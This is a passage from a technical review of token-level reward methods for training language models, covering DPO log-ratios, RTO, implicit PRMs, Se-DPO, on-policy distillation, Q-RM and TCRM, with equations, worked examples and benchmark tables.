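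The equation holds for the best policy, which a real DPO model only approximates from a limited set of pairs. As evidence that the approximation is useful, Rafailov and colleagues present an example from a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. Both errors stood out in the log-ratios, while the scores of the other tokens hardly changed, even though the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. Rafailov and colleagues describe the result as qualitative and call for larger studies.

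Rafailov and colleagues also tested searching for answers with high log-ratio rewards. Under the theory, maximising this reward along with the drift penalty is equivalent to finding the text with the highest probability under the DPO model. Beam search looks for such text by keeping several promising partial answers at each step. The share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own was 10–15% higher with five beams than with one. With even more beams, the summaries became much longer and lost more often, which they consider a sign of reward exploitation.

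Log-ratio scores are informative only when compared with each other, so a negative score doesn't necessarily mark a bad token. Averaged over the tokens that the reference model would write, the log-ratio is $-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is never positive. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before DPO. The scores of those answers then fall during DPO, even as their lead over the rejected answers grows.

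### RTO: feeding the ratios to PPO

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, add the log-ratios of a finished DPO model to PPO's usual rewards. In their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), each token of the policy's answer earns

$$\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} - \beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

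where the second term is the usual drift penalty. The last token also earns the score of a small outcome reward model, which helps keep answers from becoming extremely long or extremely short.

They support the method with a proof about searching for the best answer. Suppose the vocabulary has $A$ tokens, answers have $H$ tokens, and the true token rewards are the log-probabilities of a very good model. A learner that observes only whole-answer scores may have to try all $A^H$ answers. With token rewards, one very low reward rules out every answer that starts with the same tokens up to that point. If the good model gives some answer a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, $A^{\xi+1}$ attempts are enough. With two possible tokens, 20 positions and $\xi = 4$, that is 32 attempts instead of about a million. The proof assumes that the token rewards are exact, which a DPO model's are not, and that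 the learner starts with no idea of what a good answer looks like.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B and two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. On both, a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for answer length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard. SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not use a reference model.

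| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| PPO with one score per answer | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO, rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO, all rewards moved to the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO, log-ratios used only as shaping | 27.5 | 19.2 |

RTO did best when each token kept its own reward. Zhong, Shan and colleagues also tested a version, shown in the bottom row, that subtracts the sum of the DPO log-ratios from the last token's reward. Apart from the drift penalty, each answer's total reward then equalled the outcome model's score, so the log-ratios could no longer change which answers scored best. Results stayed about the same, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the timing of the rewards rather than from better judgment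 of the answers. RTO also matched PPO with about an eighth of the data. The main comparison covers one base model and one preference dataset, with a language model as judge.

### Implicit PRM and PRIME: replacing preferences with correctness

Maths problems come with right answers, so the training data needn't consist of pairs. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduces the implicit PRM, which learns from answers labelled right or wrong. As Gao and colleagues set out, it trains with the cross-entropy loss of an outcome reward model, but its predicted probability of correctness is $\sigma(S)$, where $S$ is the sum of the answer's log-ratios:

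$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

After training, the sum of the token rewards up to any token estimates the value of that prefix, and the sum over a step's tokens is the step's reward.

On the MATH dataset, the implicit PRM beat a Math-Shepherd-style baseline while using less than 1/38 of the training data. Training on more problems and on more answers per problem both helped, and the extra answers helped more. The cross-entropy loss still improved the generating model's results with just one answer per problem, whereas DPO needs at least two answers to compare. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement, which the paper presents as a surprise. However, those labels are themselves computed from final answers, so they may contain little that the outcome labels lack.

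Labels that are easy to obtain matter most when the reward model must be updated as the policy changes. PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) updates an implicit PRM during reinforcement learning, training it on the policy's latest answers and the results of checking them. Gao and colleagues note that frequent updates reduce both the reward model's mismatch with the policy's current answers and the policy's opportunity to exploit the reward.

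### Many allocations fit the same sum

DPO and the implicit PRM both fit the total reward for an answer, not the reward for each token, so different sets of token rewards can fit equally well if they add up to the same total. The wrong line from the shirt problem, split into four tokens for simplicity, illustrates this.

| Allocation | "20 − 5" | "=" | "16" | Line break | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
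| All on the error | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Spread evenly | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| All on the line break | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The implicit PRM's loss for this wrong answer is $\log(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.13, in all three cases, so the label provides no basis for preferring one over another. With $\beta = 1$, putting the whole reward on the error cuts the probability of "16" to 14% of its former level, while spreading the reward evenly cuts every token's probability to 61% of its former level.

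The two allocations differ only by potential-based shaping, so whether the difference matters depends on how the rewards are used. With a potential of 0 at the start, −0.5, −1 and 0.5 after the first three tokens, and 0 at the end, the shaping bonuses are −0.5, −0.5, +1.5 and −0.5. Adding them to (0, 0, −2, 0), which puts all the blame on the error, gives the even allocation (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). A trainer that credits each token with its own reward and all later ones would give the four tokens −2, −2, −2 and 0 under the first allocation, and −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5 under the even one. These differ only by a baseline, so on average they push the policy in the same direction. A trainer that credits each token with its own reward alone would penalise only the error under the first allocation, but the whole line under the even one. The difference also matters to anyone using the scores to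 locate a mistake.

Other answers in the data can narrow the choice of allocation. If another sampled answer starts with "20 − 5 =" and finishes correctly, the even allocation gives that opening a reward of −1, which the later tokens have to offset. Next-token probabilities must also sum to 1, so a model can't lower the probability of one continuation without raising that of another. If the preferences covered every possible answer, only the allocation in Rafailov and colleagues' equation would fit, but in practice each prompt has only a few answers.

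Gao and colleagues' results fit this argument. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, log-ratios from DPO scored 27.8 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, and the implicit PRM scored 25.4. Their own model, which learns a value for every prefix, scored 39.1. In choosing the best of several whole answers, the three models' accuracies were much closer, at 25.1%, 26.3% and 28.1% respectively. The summed log-ratios were thus nearly as good as the prefix-trained model's scores, but the individual log-ratios were much worse.

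### Line breaks, length and wording

Chen and colleagues, who developed Q-RM, give an example from GSM8K in which a DPO model allocated rewards poorly. It gave large rewards to line breaks in both the chosen and the rejected answer, but not to key amounts such as "$7" and "$133". They attribute this to two features of the formula. The policy's probabilities have to express both how likely a token is and how good it is, and a policy can give a wrong token a high probability. Dividing by the reference model's probability can also produce outliers. A token that goes from 0.1% to 2% has a log-ratio of 3.0, while one that goes from 60% to 90% has a log-ratio of 0.4. A small change in the probability of a formatting token can thus outweigh a large change in the probability of an important number. If both models give an incorrect "16" a probability of 90%, the error scores 0.

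*LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects to adding up the ratios because the absolute size of the total grows in proportion to the length of the answer. With an average of −0.01 per token, an answer of 200 tokens totals −2 and one of 1,000 tokens totals −10. Wrong solutions to reasoning problems tend to be longer than right ones, so the total partly measures length and is an unreliable guide to correctness.

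Length bias is worse without a reference model. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) derive token rewards from ordinary fine-tuning on written demonstrations, without preferences or correctness labels. They prove that the fine-tuned model's log-probability for a token is also a reward plus a change in value. But log-probabilities are never positive, so a policy trained to maximise their sum learns to stop early. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability given by a checkpoint from halfway through the fine-tuning. This removes the constant push towards short answers, although the size of the sum can still grow with length. Reinforcement learning on these rewards improved on the fine-tuned models across four base models and four benchmarks.

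Li, Vu and colleagues also show that if training raises the total log-ratio reward by $m$, the true reward rises by at least $m - 2H\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the maximum length and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any token's reward. With 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, this lower bound is $m - 10$, so it guarantees little for long answers.

Yang and colleagues also object to training a policy so that its log-ratio equals the checked reward, because the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ no longer cancels when single labels replace pairs. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The best policy doubles the probability of the right answers, which gives them a total log-ratio of only 0.07, and nearly eliminates the wrong ones, at −0.93. Training the totals towards 1 and 0 instead would require each right answer to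 become 22,000 times as likely. The model can do this for a few sampled answers only by taking probability away from everything else it might write. Yang and colleagues cite the PRIME paper's finding that such training damages the policy's ability to generate text.

Their remedy keeps the formula but applies the log-ratio only to an otherwise unused special token at the end of the answer, and trains it to match the verifier's reward. The reference model gives this token a probability below $e^{-20}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward of 1 raises that to about $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000, so the token hardly affects the text. The answer's length no longer affects the score, but the method produces a single outcome score instead of a score for each token.

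A log-ratio reward may also generalise poorly to new wording. Gao and colleagues cite two studies, one by Lin and colleagues from 2024 and one by Razin and colleagues, as showing that such rewards can do worse on unfamiliar text than a model with an explicit scoring layer, and may depend heavily on superficial features of tokens. A formula in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) helps explain why. Suppose that training changes only the model's last layer, and that one update makes token $a$ more likely after some prefix. The effect on the log-probability of token $b$ after another prefix is proportional to the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two prefixes, multiplied by

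$$\rho = (e_a - p)\cdot(e_b - q).$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the next-token probabilities after the two prefixes, and $e_a$ is a list with a 1 for token $a$ and 0 for every other token. Suppose both prefixes give "15" and "fifteen" 40% each and a third token 20%. If an update rewards "15" at one prefix, then at the other $\rho$ is +0.56 for "15" but −0.44 for "fifteen". When the two prefixes are similar, rewarding "15" therefore lowers the score of "fifteen", even though they mean the same thing. An explicit scoring layer has no factor $\rho$, so its update depends only on how similar the representations are, and rewarding one answer can also raise the score of a paraphrase.

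### Repairs inside preference optimisation

Defenders of the log-ratio reward reply that such failures come from how developers train and read the ratios. Gao and colleagues, who criticise the implicit PRM, accept the ratio and use it in their own model to represent the value of each prefix. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, argue that the noise on punctuation and line breaks reflects an early stage of training. They tracked the tokens with the largest log-ratios during DPO and found only 56% overlap between early and late stages, with the ranking settling gradually. These results don't show that the scores become correct, because the paper measures stability by correlation with the final checkpoint, which must reach 1 at the end of training even if the final ranking is poor.

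Two methods feed the ratios back into DPO as weights, so that some tokens count for more than others. TGDPO, from Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), first trains an ordinary DPO model and takes its log-ratio $\hat r_t$ for each token. It then trains a new model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\sum_{t}\beta\,(1+\alpha\hat r_t^{\,c})\log\frac{\pi(y_t^c\mid s_t^c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t^c\mid s_t^c)} - \sum_{t}\beta\,(1-\alpha\hat r_t^{\,r})\log\frac{\pi(y_t^r\mid s_t^r)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t^r\mid s_t^r)}\right),$$

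where $c$ marks the chosen answer and $r$ the rejected one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a token with a log-ratio of +0.4 gets a weight of 1.2 in a chosen answer and 0.8 in a rejected one. At −0.4 the weights are reversed. Zhu and colleagues write that a low weight leads the policy to make a bad token in a chosen answer less likely. In fact the weight remains positive, so the loss still pushes that token's probability up, only less strongly.

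Se-DPO updates its token weights throughout training. Zhao and colleagues derive that a token's weight should be proportional to the size of its true reward divided by the variance of the noise in its estimate. They approximate the reward's size with the size of the current log-ratio, and the noise variance with the reference model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token. In their data, entropy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the noise. A small network learns how to combine the two measures, and the method scales the weights to average 1 within each answer.

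The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are raw win rates, so they aren't comparable with those for RTO.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Se-DPO with weights frozen early | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 42.5% | 40.5% | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

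Updating the weights clearly helps on the first two benchmarks, but on MT-Bench the model scores a full point lower after Se-DPO than before. Zhao and colleagues point out that MT-Bench averages absolute ratings while the other benchmarks count wins, and they leave the trade-off for future work. Se-DPO's answers are longer than DPO's, but it keeps a large lead over DPO when AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length.

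These repairs don't solve the allocation problem. The weights come from the same ratios, fitted to the same whole-answer comparisons, so they add no information about where an answer went wrong. With unequal weights, the value terms no longer cancel as they do in plain DPO. Both methods drop the remainder, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. One of TGDPO's results suggests that accurate ratios matter little. Zhu and colleagues took token rewards from two DPO models with win rates of 34.8% and 41.7% on AlpacaEval 2. TGDPO reached 42.8% with the weaker model's rewards and 43.9% with the stronger one's.

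TGDPO appears to make training more stable. When Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rate dropped from 41.7% to 30.7% and SimPO's from 39.8% to 4.6%, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%.

### A stronger teacher in the numerator

The model in the numerator needn't have learned from preferences or correctness labels. In on-policy distillation, it is a teacher whose behaviour the policy, here called the student, should copy. Ordinary distillation trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. In the on-policy version the student writes the answer, and each of its tokens earns

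$$r_t = \log\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid s_t) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{student}}(y_t\mid s_t).$$

Suppose the student gives "15" a probability of 65% and "16" a probability of 30%, while the teacher gives them 98% and 1%. Writing "15" gives a reward of +0.41, and writing "16" gives −3.40. The penalty applies to the exact token that is wrong, in a mistake the student actually makes. The total reward, averaged over the student's own answers, is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{student}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}})$, so it is highest, at zero, when the student matches the teacher exactly.

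If RTO's coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal, the reference model cancels and each token's reward is $\beta(\log\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}} - \log\pi)$. This is on-policy distillation with the DPO model as teacher, except that RTO adds an outcome score at the end. If $\beta_1$ is larger than $\beta_2$, the reward pushes the policy past the DPO model, in the same direction that the DPO model moved from the reference.

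Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, use distillation to help a policy learn more from a fixed set of answers. They sample 16 answers to each of 1,000 maths problems and train a copy of the policy on them for dozens of steps, far more than usual. The original policy then learns from the log-ratios of this copy, the teacher, while PPO's clipping keeps the policy close to where it started. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored 68.5% before training.

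| Teacher's training loss | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.0% | 69.2% |
| Implicit PRM's loss | 72.9% | 73.3% |
| Squared error, no limit on drift | 36.4% | 71.1% |

The teacher in the second row trained on the loss that fits a policy's own log-ratios to correctness labels. Yang and colleagues warned about something close to this, but the teacher became better at solving problems, so damage isn't inevitable. The student did slightly better than the teacher and drifted less from the original model. In a separate series of runs, the student's KL divergence from the original model after one round of distillation was about a quarter of its teacher's. Repeating the procedure six times, with different signals in later rounds, raised average accuracy on three of the problem sets from 67.9% to 80.6%. Without distillation, a second round of training added only 0.2 points.

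The squared-error teacher was far worse than the student it taught. During its training, the probability of correct answers first fell and then recovered, and the reward compared the final teacher with a checkpoint from the period when it was falling. A ratio can therefore provide a useful reward even if neither model is good at the task.

The choice of denominator affects whether a student can surpass its teacher. Chen, Wang and Yan normally divide by the student's probabilities from before distillation, which stay fixed. In one test, the teacher scored 61.0% on a contest. Dividing by the fixed probabilities raised the student to 65.1% in ten steps, while dividing by the current student's probabilities raised it to 61.2%. The fixed ratio keeps rewarding the same tokens after the student has caught up with the teacher. But a teacher trained with a looser limit on drift reached 67.6% on its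 own, and its student didn't beat it, so part of the earlier gain came from correcting for a poorly tuned teacher.

Whether a teacher counts as a reward model depends on the definition. It scores every token, and a trainer can use that score exactly like a log-ratio from DPO. It also avoids part of the allocation problem, because the teacher's probability sets the target at each token, so there is no total to divide among tokens. But the score measures agreement with the teacher rather than the quality of the answer. If the teacher is confident in "16", the student loses reward for writing "15". A teacher trained on whole-answer labels, as in Chen, Wang and Yan's experiments, also passes on whatever allocation its own training produced.

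## Token-level rewards from models that score each token or prefix

A model that only scores text avoids a conflict in log-ratio rewards, which rely on next-token probabilities that also have to reflect how common the text is. Its training labels usually still cover whole answers, so developers need a rule that connects many token scores to one label. One approach averages the token scores and fits the average to people's preferences. Another trains the score at every token to predict the final result.

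### Averaging token scores

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, give each token a score between 0 and 1 and combine the scores into a single score $e$ for the answer. They sample $K$ answers to the same prompt, rank them from best to worst, and train the scores to make that ranking likely:

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(e_k)}{\sum_{i=k}^{K}\exp(e_i)}$$

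The formula treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best answer, then of the best remaining answer, and so on. With two answers, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Summing positive token scores would favour long answers. For example, twenty tokens at 0.4 each total 8, which beats ten tokens at 0.6 each, with a total of 6. Yang, Zhang and colleagues therefore use the average score, multiplied by the mean length of the competing answers to keep the scale. They also tried smooth versions of the maximum and the minimum. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the average scored 40.9 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, while the smooth maximum scored 40.0. The smooth maximum did slightly better than the average (83.3% against 82.8%) at writing five-token prompts for a news classifier, where one keyword such as "Category" can make a prompt work.

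When no example outputs are available, the policy learns to choose tokens that score highly themselves, ignoring the scores of later tokens. Replacing the token scores with one score per answer, learned from the same preferences, removed most of the method's advantage over earlier methods. The experiments used small models, and automatic metrics in place of human preferences. In a 2025 update, Yang, Zhang and colleagues report that the approach also works with PPO and 8-billion-parameter models. Their newer method scores segments of text that each have a complete meaning, because they found single tokens too small a unit.

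### Deriving Q-RM

Chen and colleagues also average over tokens in Q-RM, but derive an interpretation of the scores. They assume that each token has a true reward and that preferences depend on the difference between two answers' average rewards. They then define a "discriminative policy" $\phi$, which is a language model that never writes text. For each possible next token $a$ after prefix $s$, it produces an unnormalised score called a logit, $Z(s,a)$. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

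$$\phi(s,a) = \frac{e^{Z(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Z(s,a')}}$$

The best such policy, $\phi^*$, maximises total reward plus a bonus of $\beta$ times its entropy. A policy with that goal gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{Q^*/\beta}$, so

$$\beta\log\phi^* = Q^* - V^*.$$

The action value $Q^*$ is the token's reward plus the value of the next prefix. Substituting this gives

$$r = \beta\log\phi^* + V^*(s) - V^*(s'),$$

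where $s$ and $s'$ are the prefixes before and after the token. Rafailov and colleagues' equation for log-ratios has the same form, but with a reference model. When one averages the rewards over an answer of $T$ tokens, the intermediate values cancel and only $V^*(s_0)/T$ remains. The chance that a person prefers the chosen answer is therefore

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\big(\bar R_c - \bar R_r - \delta\big), \qquad \delta = \Big(\frac{1}{T_r} - \frac{1}{T_c}\Big)V^*(s_0),$$

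where $\bar R$ is an answer's average of $\beta\log\phi^*$, and $T_c$ and $T_r$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers.

Computing $\log\phi^*$ takes a sum over the whole vocabulary at every token. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues separate out the largest logit at each position, $Z^{\max}_t$:

$$\log\phi^*(s_t,a_t) = Z(s_t,a_t) - Z^{\max}_t - \log\sum_{a} e^{Z(s_t,a) - Z^{\max}_t}$$

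They prove that the last term lies between zero and the entropy of $\phi^*$ at that position. If the best policy is nearly certain of every token, the term is close to zero, so they drop it. The remaining corrections go into a margin $\gamma$, which gives the training loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\bar Z_c - \bar Z_r) - \gamma\big), \qquad \gamma = \delta + \beta\big(\bar Z^{\max}_c - \bar Z^{\max}_r\big),$$

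where the bars again mean averages over an answer's tokens. In practice they set $\gamma$ to 2 for every pair and $\beta$ to 0.2. At these settings, the chosen answer's average logit must be 10 higher than the rejected one's before the loss falls to 0.69.

The derivation also shows why a logit could serve as credit. The probabilities of $\phi^*$ are proportional to both $e^{Z}$ and $e^{Q^*/\beta}$, so at a given prefix, $\beta Z$ and $Q^*$ differ by the same constant for every token. Subtracting the average over tokens from either one therefore gives the same advantage.

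### How well the approximations hold

Chen and colleagues support the assumption of near-zero entropy with a measured average of 0.078 on Llama-2-70B-Chat. With $\beta = 0.2$, an entropy that low changes the argument of $\sigma$ by at most 0.016. Even if the policy were split evenly between two tokens at every position, the change would be at most 0.14. However, they measured a language model before any reward training. The loss acts only on tokens that appear in the answers and doesn't keep the other tokens' logits low, so the entropy may rise during training, though this is still the safer of the two approximations.

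Using a constant margin is harder to justify, because the exact $\gamma$ depends on the prompt, through $V^*(s_0)$, and on both answers' lengths and logits. Suppose $V^*(s_0)$ is 100, one answer has 100 tokens and the other has 200. Then $\delta$ is −0.5 if the person chose the shorter answer and +0.5 if they chose the longer one. Every part of the exact $\gamma$ changes sign like this when the answers are swapped, so the two preference probabilities add up to 100%. A nonzero constant keeps the same sign, so the probabilities don't add up to 100%. With $\gamma = 2$, for example, two answers with the same average logit each have a 12% chance of being preferred.

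The constant therefore works more as a training margin, like the one in Llama 2's reward model, than as an approximation. Chen and colleagues tried 1, 2 and 5 and found that 2 worked best. They acknowledge that the exact value differs between pairs but report stable results across tasks.

Fixing $\gamma$ also weakens the link between logits and action values. Adding the same number to every logit at a prefix leaves $\log\phi^*$ unchanged but changes the simplified loss. The model can lower that loss by raising all the logits after promising prefixes, without learning which next token is better. The loss still fits only an average, so it has the same allocation problem as log-ratio rewards.

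### Using the logits as credit

Before training a policy, Chen and colleagues standardise the logits of all the tokens in a batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the mean is 12 and the standard deviation 4, a correct "15" with a logit of 16 gets +1, and an incorrect "16" with a logit of 2 gets −2.5. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient without a critic or clipping, uses these numbers directly as credit. In PPO, the credit is

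$$A_t = \hat Z(s_t,a_t) - \hat V(s_t) - \text{drift penalty},$$

where $\hat Z$ is the standardised logit and the critic $\hat V$ learns to predict it. PPO doesn't need to add up later rewards here, because an action value already includes them.

Chen and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The critic learns the average logit of the tokens that the current policy generates, but their theory requires the average under $\phi^*$. They also treat Bradley–Terry scores as absolute returns, although these scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Both weaknesses are less serious than they sound, because an error that is the same for every possible token at a prefix acts as a baseline, adding noise without biasing the policy gradient. An error in the ranking of tokens at the same prefix would do more harm, and the whole-answer labels don't directly test that ranking.

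### Copying the label to every prefix

Some models have a separate training target for each prefix, so they must fit every target rather than only the total or average of their scores. The simplest target is the label of the whole answer, which Cobbe and colleagues copied to every token when training their GSM8K verifier in 2021.

With enough data, a model trained on these labels predicts the prefix value of the policy that wrote the answers, so it measures the chance of success rather than local correctness. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) proves this and argues that the chance of success is the right quantity for guiding a search, because the aim is to find the unfinished answer most likely to succeed. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. A 7-billion-parameter policy solved 11% of the puzzles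 when it always wrote the most probable token, and 11.7% with a majority vote over 100 answers. It solved 78.7% when a value model chose among 20 partial solutions at each step.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) objects that copying one answer's reward to every prefix ignores how the prefixes differ. It proposes matching only the aggregate of the predicted values to the reward, and reports more stable scores. A single answer's reward is indeed a very noisy estimate of an early prefix's value. However, copied labels are correct on average, and matching only the aggregate reduces the noise but brings back the allocation problem.

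### Learning from later predictions

Another way to reduce the noise is to use the model's own later predictions as targets. A calibrated prediction must equal the average of the predictions one token later. If "20 − 5 =" continues with "15" 90% of the time and with "16" otherwise, and those prefixes have values of 0.95 and 0.1, the value before the choice must be 0.865. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, use this property to build a loss called TC-λ. For an answer of $T$ tokens with label $z$, the target at token $t$ is

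$$g_t = \lambda^{T-t} z + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}p_{t+k},$$

where $p_{t+k}$ is the model's prediction $k$ tokens later, which the trainer treats as fixed. At $\lambda = 1$, every prefix gets the answer's label, as in the 2021 verifier. At $\lambda = 0$, each prefix learns only from the next one, and the label reaches early prefixes gradually over many updates. This is temporal-difference learning, an established method for learning values in reinforcement learning. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the label has a weight of 36% twenty tokens before the end.

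Maystre and colleagues prove that learning from the next state can require much less data than learning from copied labels. In their example, each sequence passes through several layers of $W$ states and moves at random from one layer to the next. With enough data, learning from the next state makes the expected squared error for a state in the first layer $W$ times smaller. Paths from different starting states cross, so the estimate for one starting state can also use the outcomes of paths that began in others.

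Two answers that differ in one early token, however, never share a prefix after that point, even if they continue identically. If a model stored a separate number for each prefix, the two methods would give the same estimates. Any advantage for language models must therefore come from how the network generalises between similar prefixes or from the training process. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not strictly apply to language models.

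In experiments on one text classification dataset, a model trained on copied labels had to be about ten times larger to match TC-λ. Maystre and colleagues also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier on GSM8K. After eight tokens, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one almost 70% of the time. They then started twice as many answers as needed and, after ten tokens, dropped the half that the verifier scored lower. At equal accuracy, this took 23–33% fewer tokens than completing every answer.

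### TCRM: making a preference model predict its own final score

An ordinary preference model also produces a number at every token, but training uses only the last one. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, introduces temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM), which trains the others to predict the last. Write $r_k$ for the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ for the final score. TCRM adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss for both the chosen and the rejected answer:

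$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k<K}\big(r_k - \mathrm{sg}[r_K]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k<K}\big(r_k - \mathrm{sg}[r_{k+1}]\big)^2$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop-gradient", means that the trainer treats the number in brackets as fixed, so only the earlier score moves towards the later one.

The lookahead penalty is a Monte Carlo method, since it compares each prefix's score with the final score of one complete answer. The smoothness penalty is a temporal-difference method. They resemble TC-λ at $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$ respectively, but use the model's own final score instead of a correctness label. Nikulkov proves that the lookahead penalty is lowest when each score is the expected final score given the text so far. Minimising the smoothness penalty token by token from the end gives the same scores. An error in the final score therefore distorts all the earlier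 scores.

The penalties need small weights. Nikulkov gives the lookahead penalty a weight of 0.01 and the smoothness penalty 0.1. In a test with the lookahead penalty alone, raising its weight to 1 reduced accuracy on complete answers from about 93% to 73%.

Nikulkov tested the intermediate scores by measuring how often each model identified the preferred answer from the first half of both answers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

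| Base model | Ordinary reward model | Implicit PRM (DPO loss) | TC-λ | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 77.8% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 79.8% | 71.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 79.7% | 86.3% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 78.3% | – | 88.9% |

TCRM reached these figures with almost no loss of accuracy on complete answers. The implicit PRM did better on half-answers with some of the smaller models, but on complete answers it was six to eleven points less accurate than an ordinary reward model. When TCRM was trained on one preference dataset, its accuracy on half-answers was 84.6% for new pairs from that dataset but 58.0% for pairs from another. Its accuracy on complete answers also fell, from 92.1% to 62.6%.

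In one example, an answer listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. TCRM's score dropped sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered as correct numbers followed. These intermediate scores only approximate the expected final score. Nikulkov found that when an intermediate score was high, the final score tended to be even higher, so the model gave too little weight to the text so far.

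### One model for reward and value

PPO normally needs a reward model for complete answers and a critic for prefixes, but a TCRM can serve as both. In Nikulkov's tests with 8-billion-parameter models, using one frozen TCRM for both reduced peak memory per GPU by 27%, from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes, and the time per training step by 19%, from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds. Another version froze the TCRM as the reward model and trained a small add-on to turn it into a critic. It saved as much memory, but its steps took 2% longer.

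The policies were about equally good. A language model judging pairs of answers preferred the policy trained with the add-on 33.7% of the time and the ordinary PPO policy 34.3% of the time, with the rest ties or inconsistent verdicts. The evidence for the fully frozen version is similar scores from a separate reward model.

These runs provide little evidence on whether TCRM's token-to-token changes assign credit well. Nikulkov set PPO's $\lambda$ to 1, so each token's credit was the final reward minus the predicted value at that point. The prediction served only as a baseline, so its errors couldn't bias the policy gradient.

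### Finding errors without step labels

ProcessBench tests the intermediate scores more directly, because a model has to find the first wrong step. Nikulkov trained a maths version of TCRM on the same data as the implicit PRM, where the labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. The table gives F1 scores, which combine accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

| Model | Labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
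|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCRM, 8B, general data | Whole answers | 30.1 | 18.0 | 23.7 |
| Implicit PRM, 8B | Whole answers | 72.1 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| TCRM, 8B, maths data | Whole answers | 68.9 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B, trained on PRM800K | Steps | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Steps | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Steps | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

TCRM has the best average of the models without step labels, by only 1.7 points, but it is far behind the best step-labelled models. Size doesn't explain the gap, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 73.5. The base model may explain part of it, since two step-labelled models built on the same Llama model as TCRM averaged only 28.4 and 26.6.

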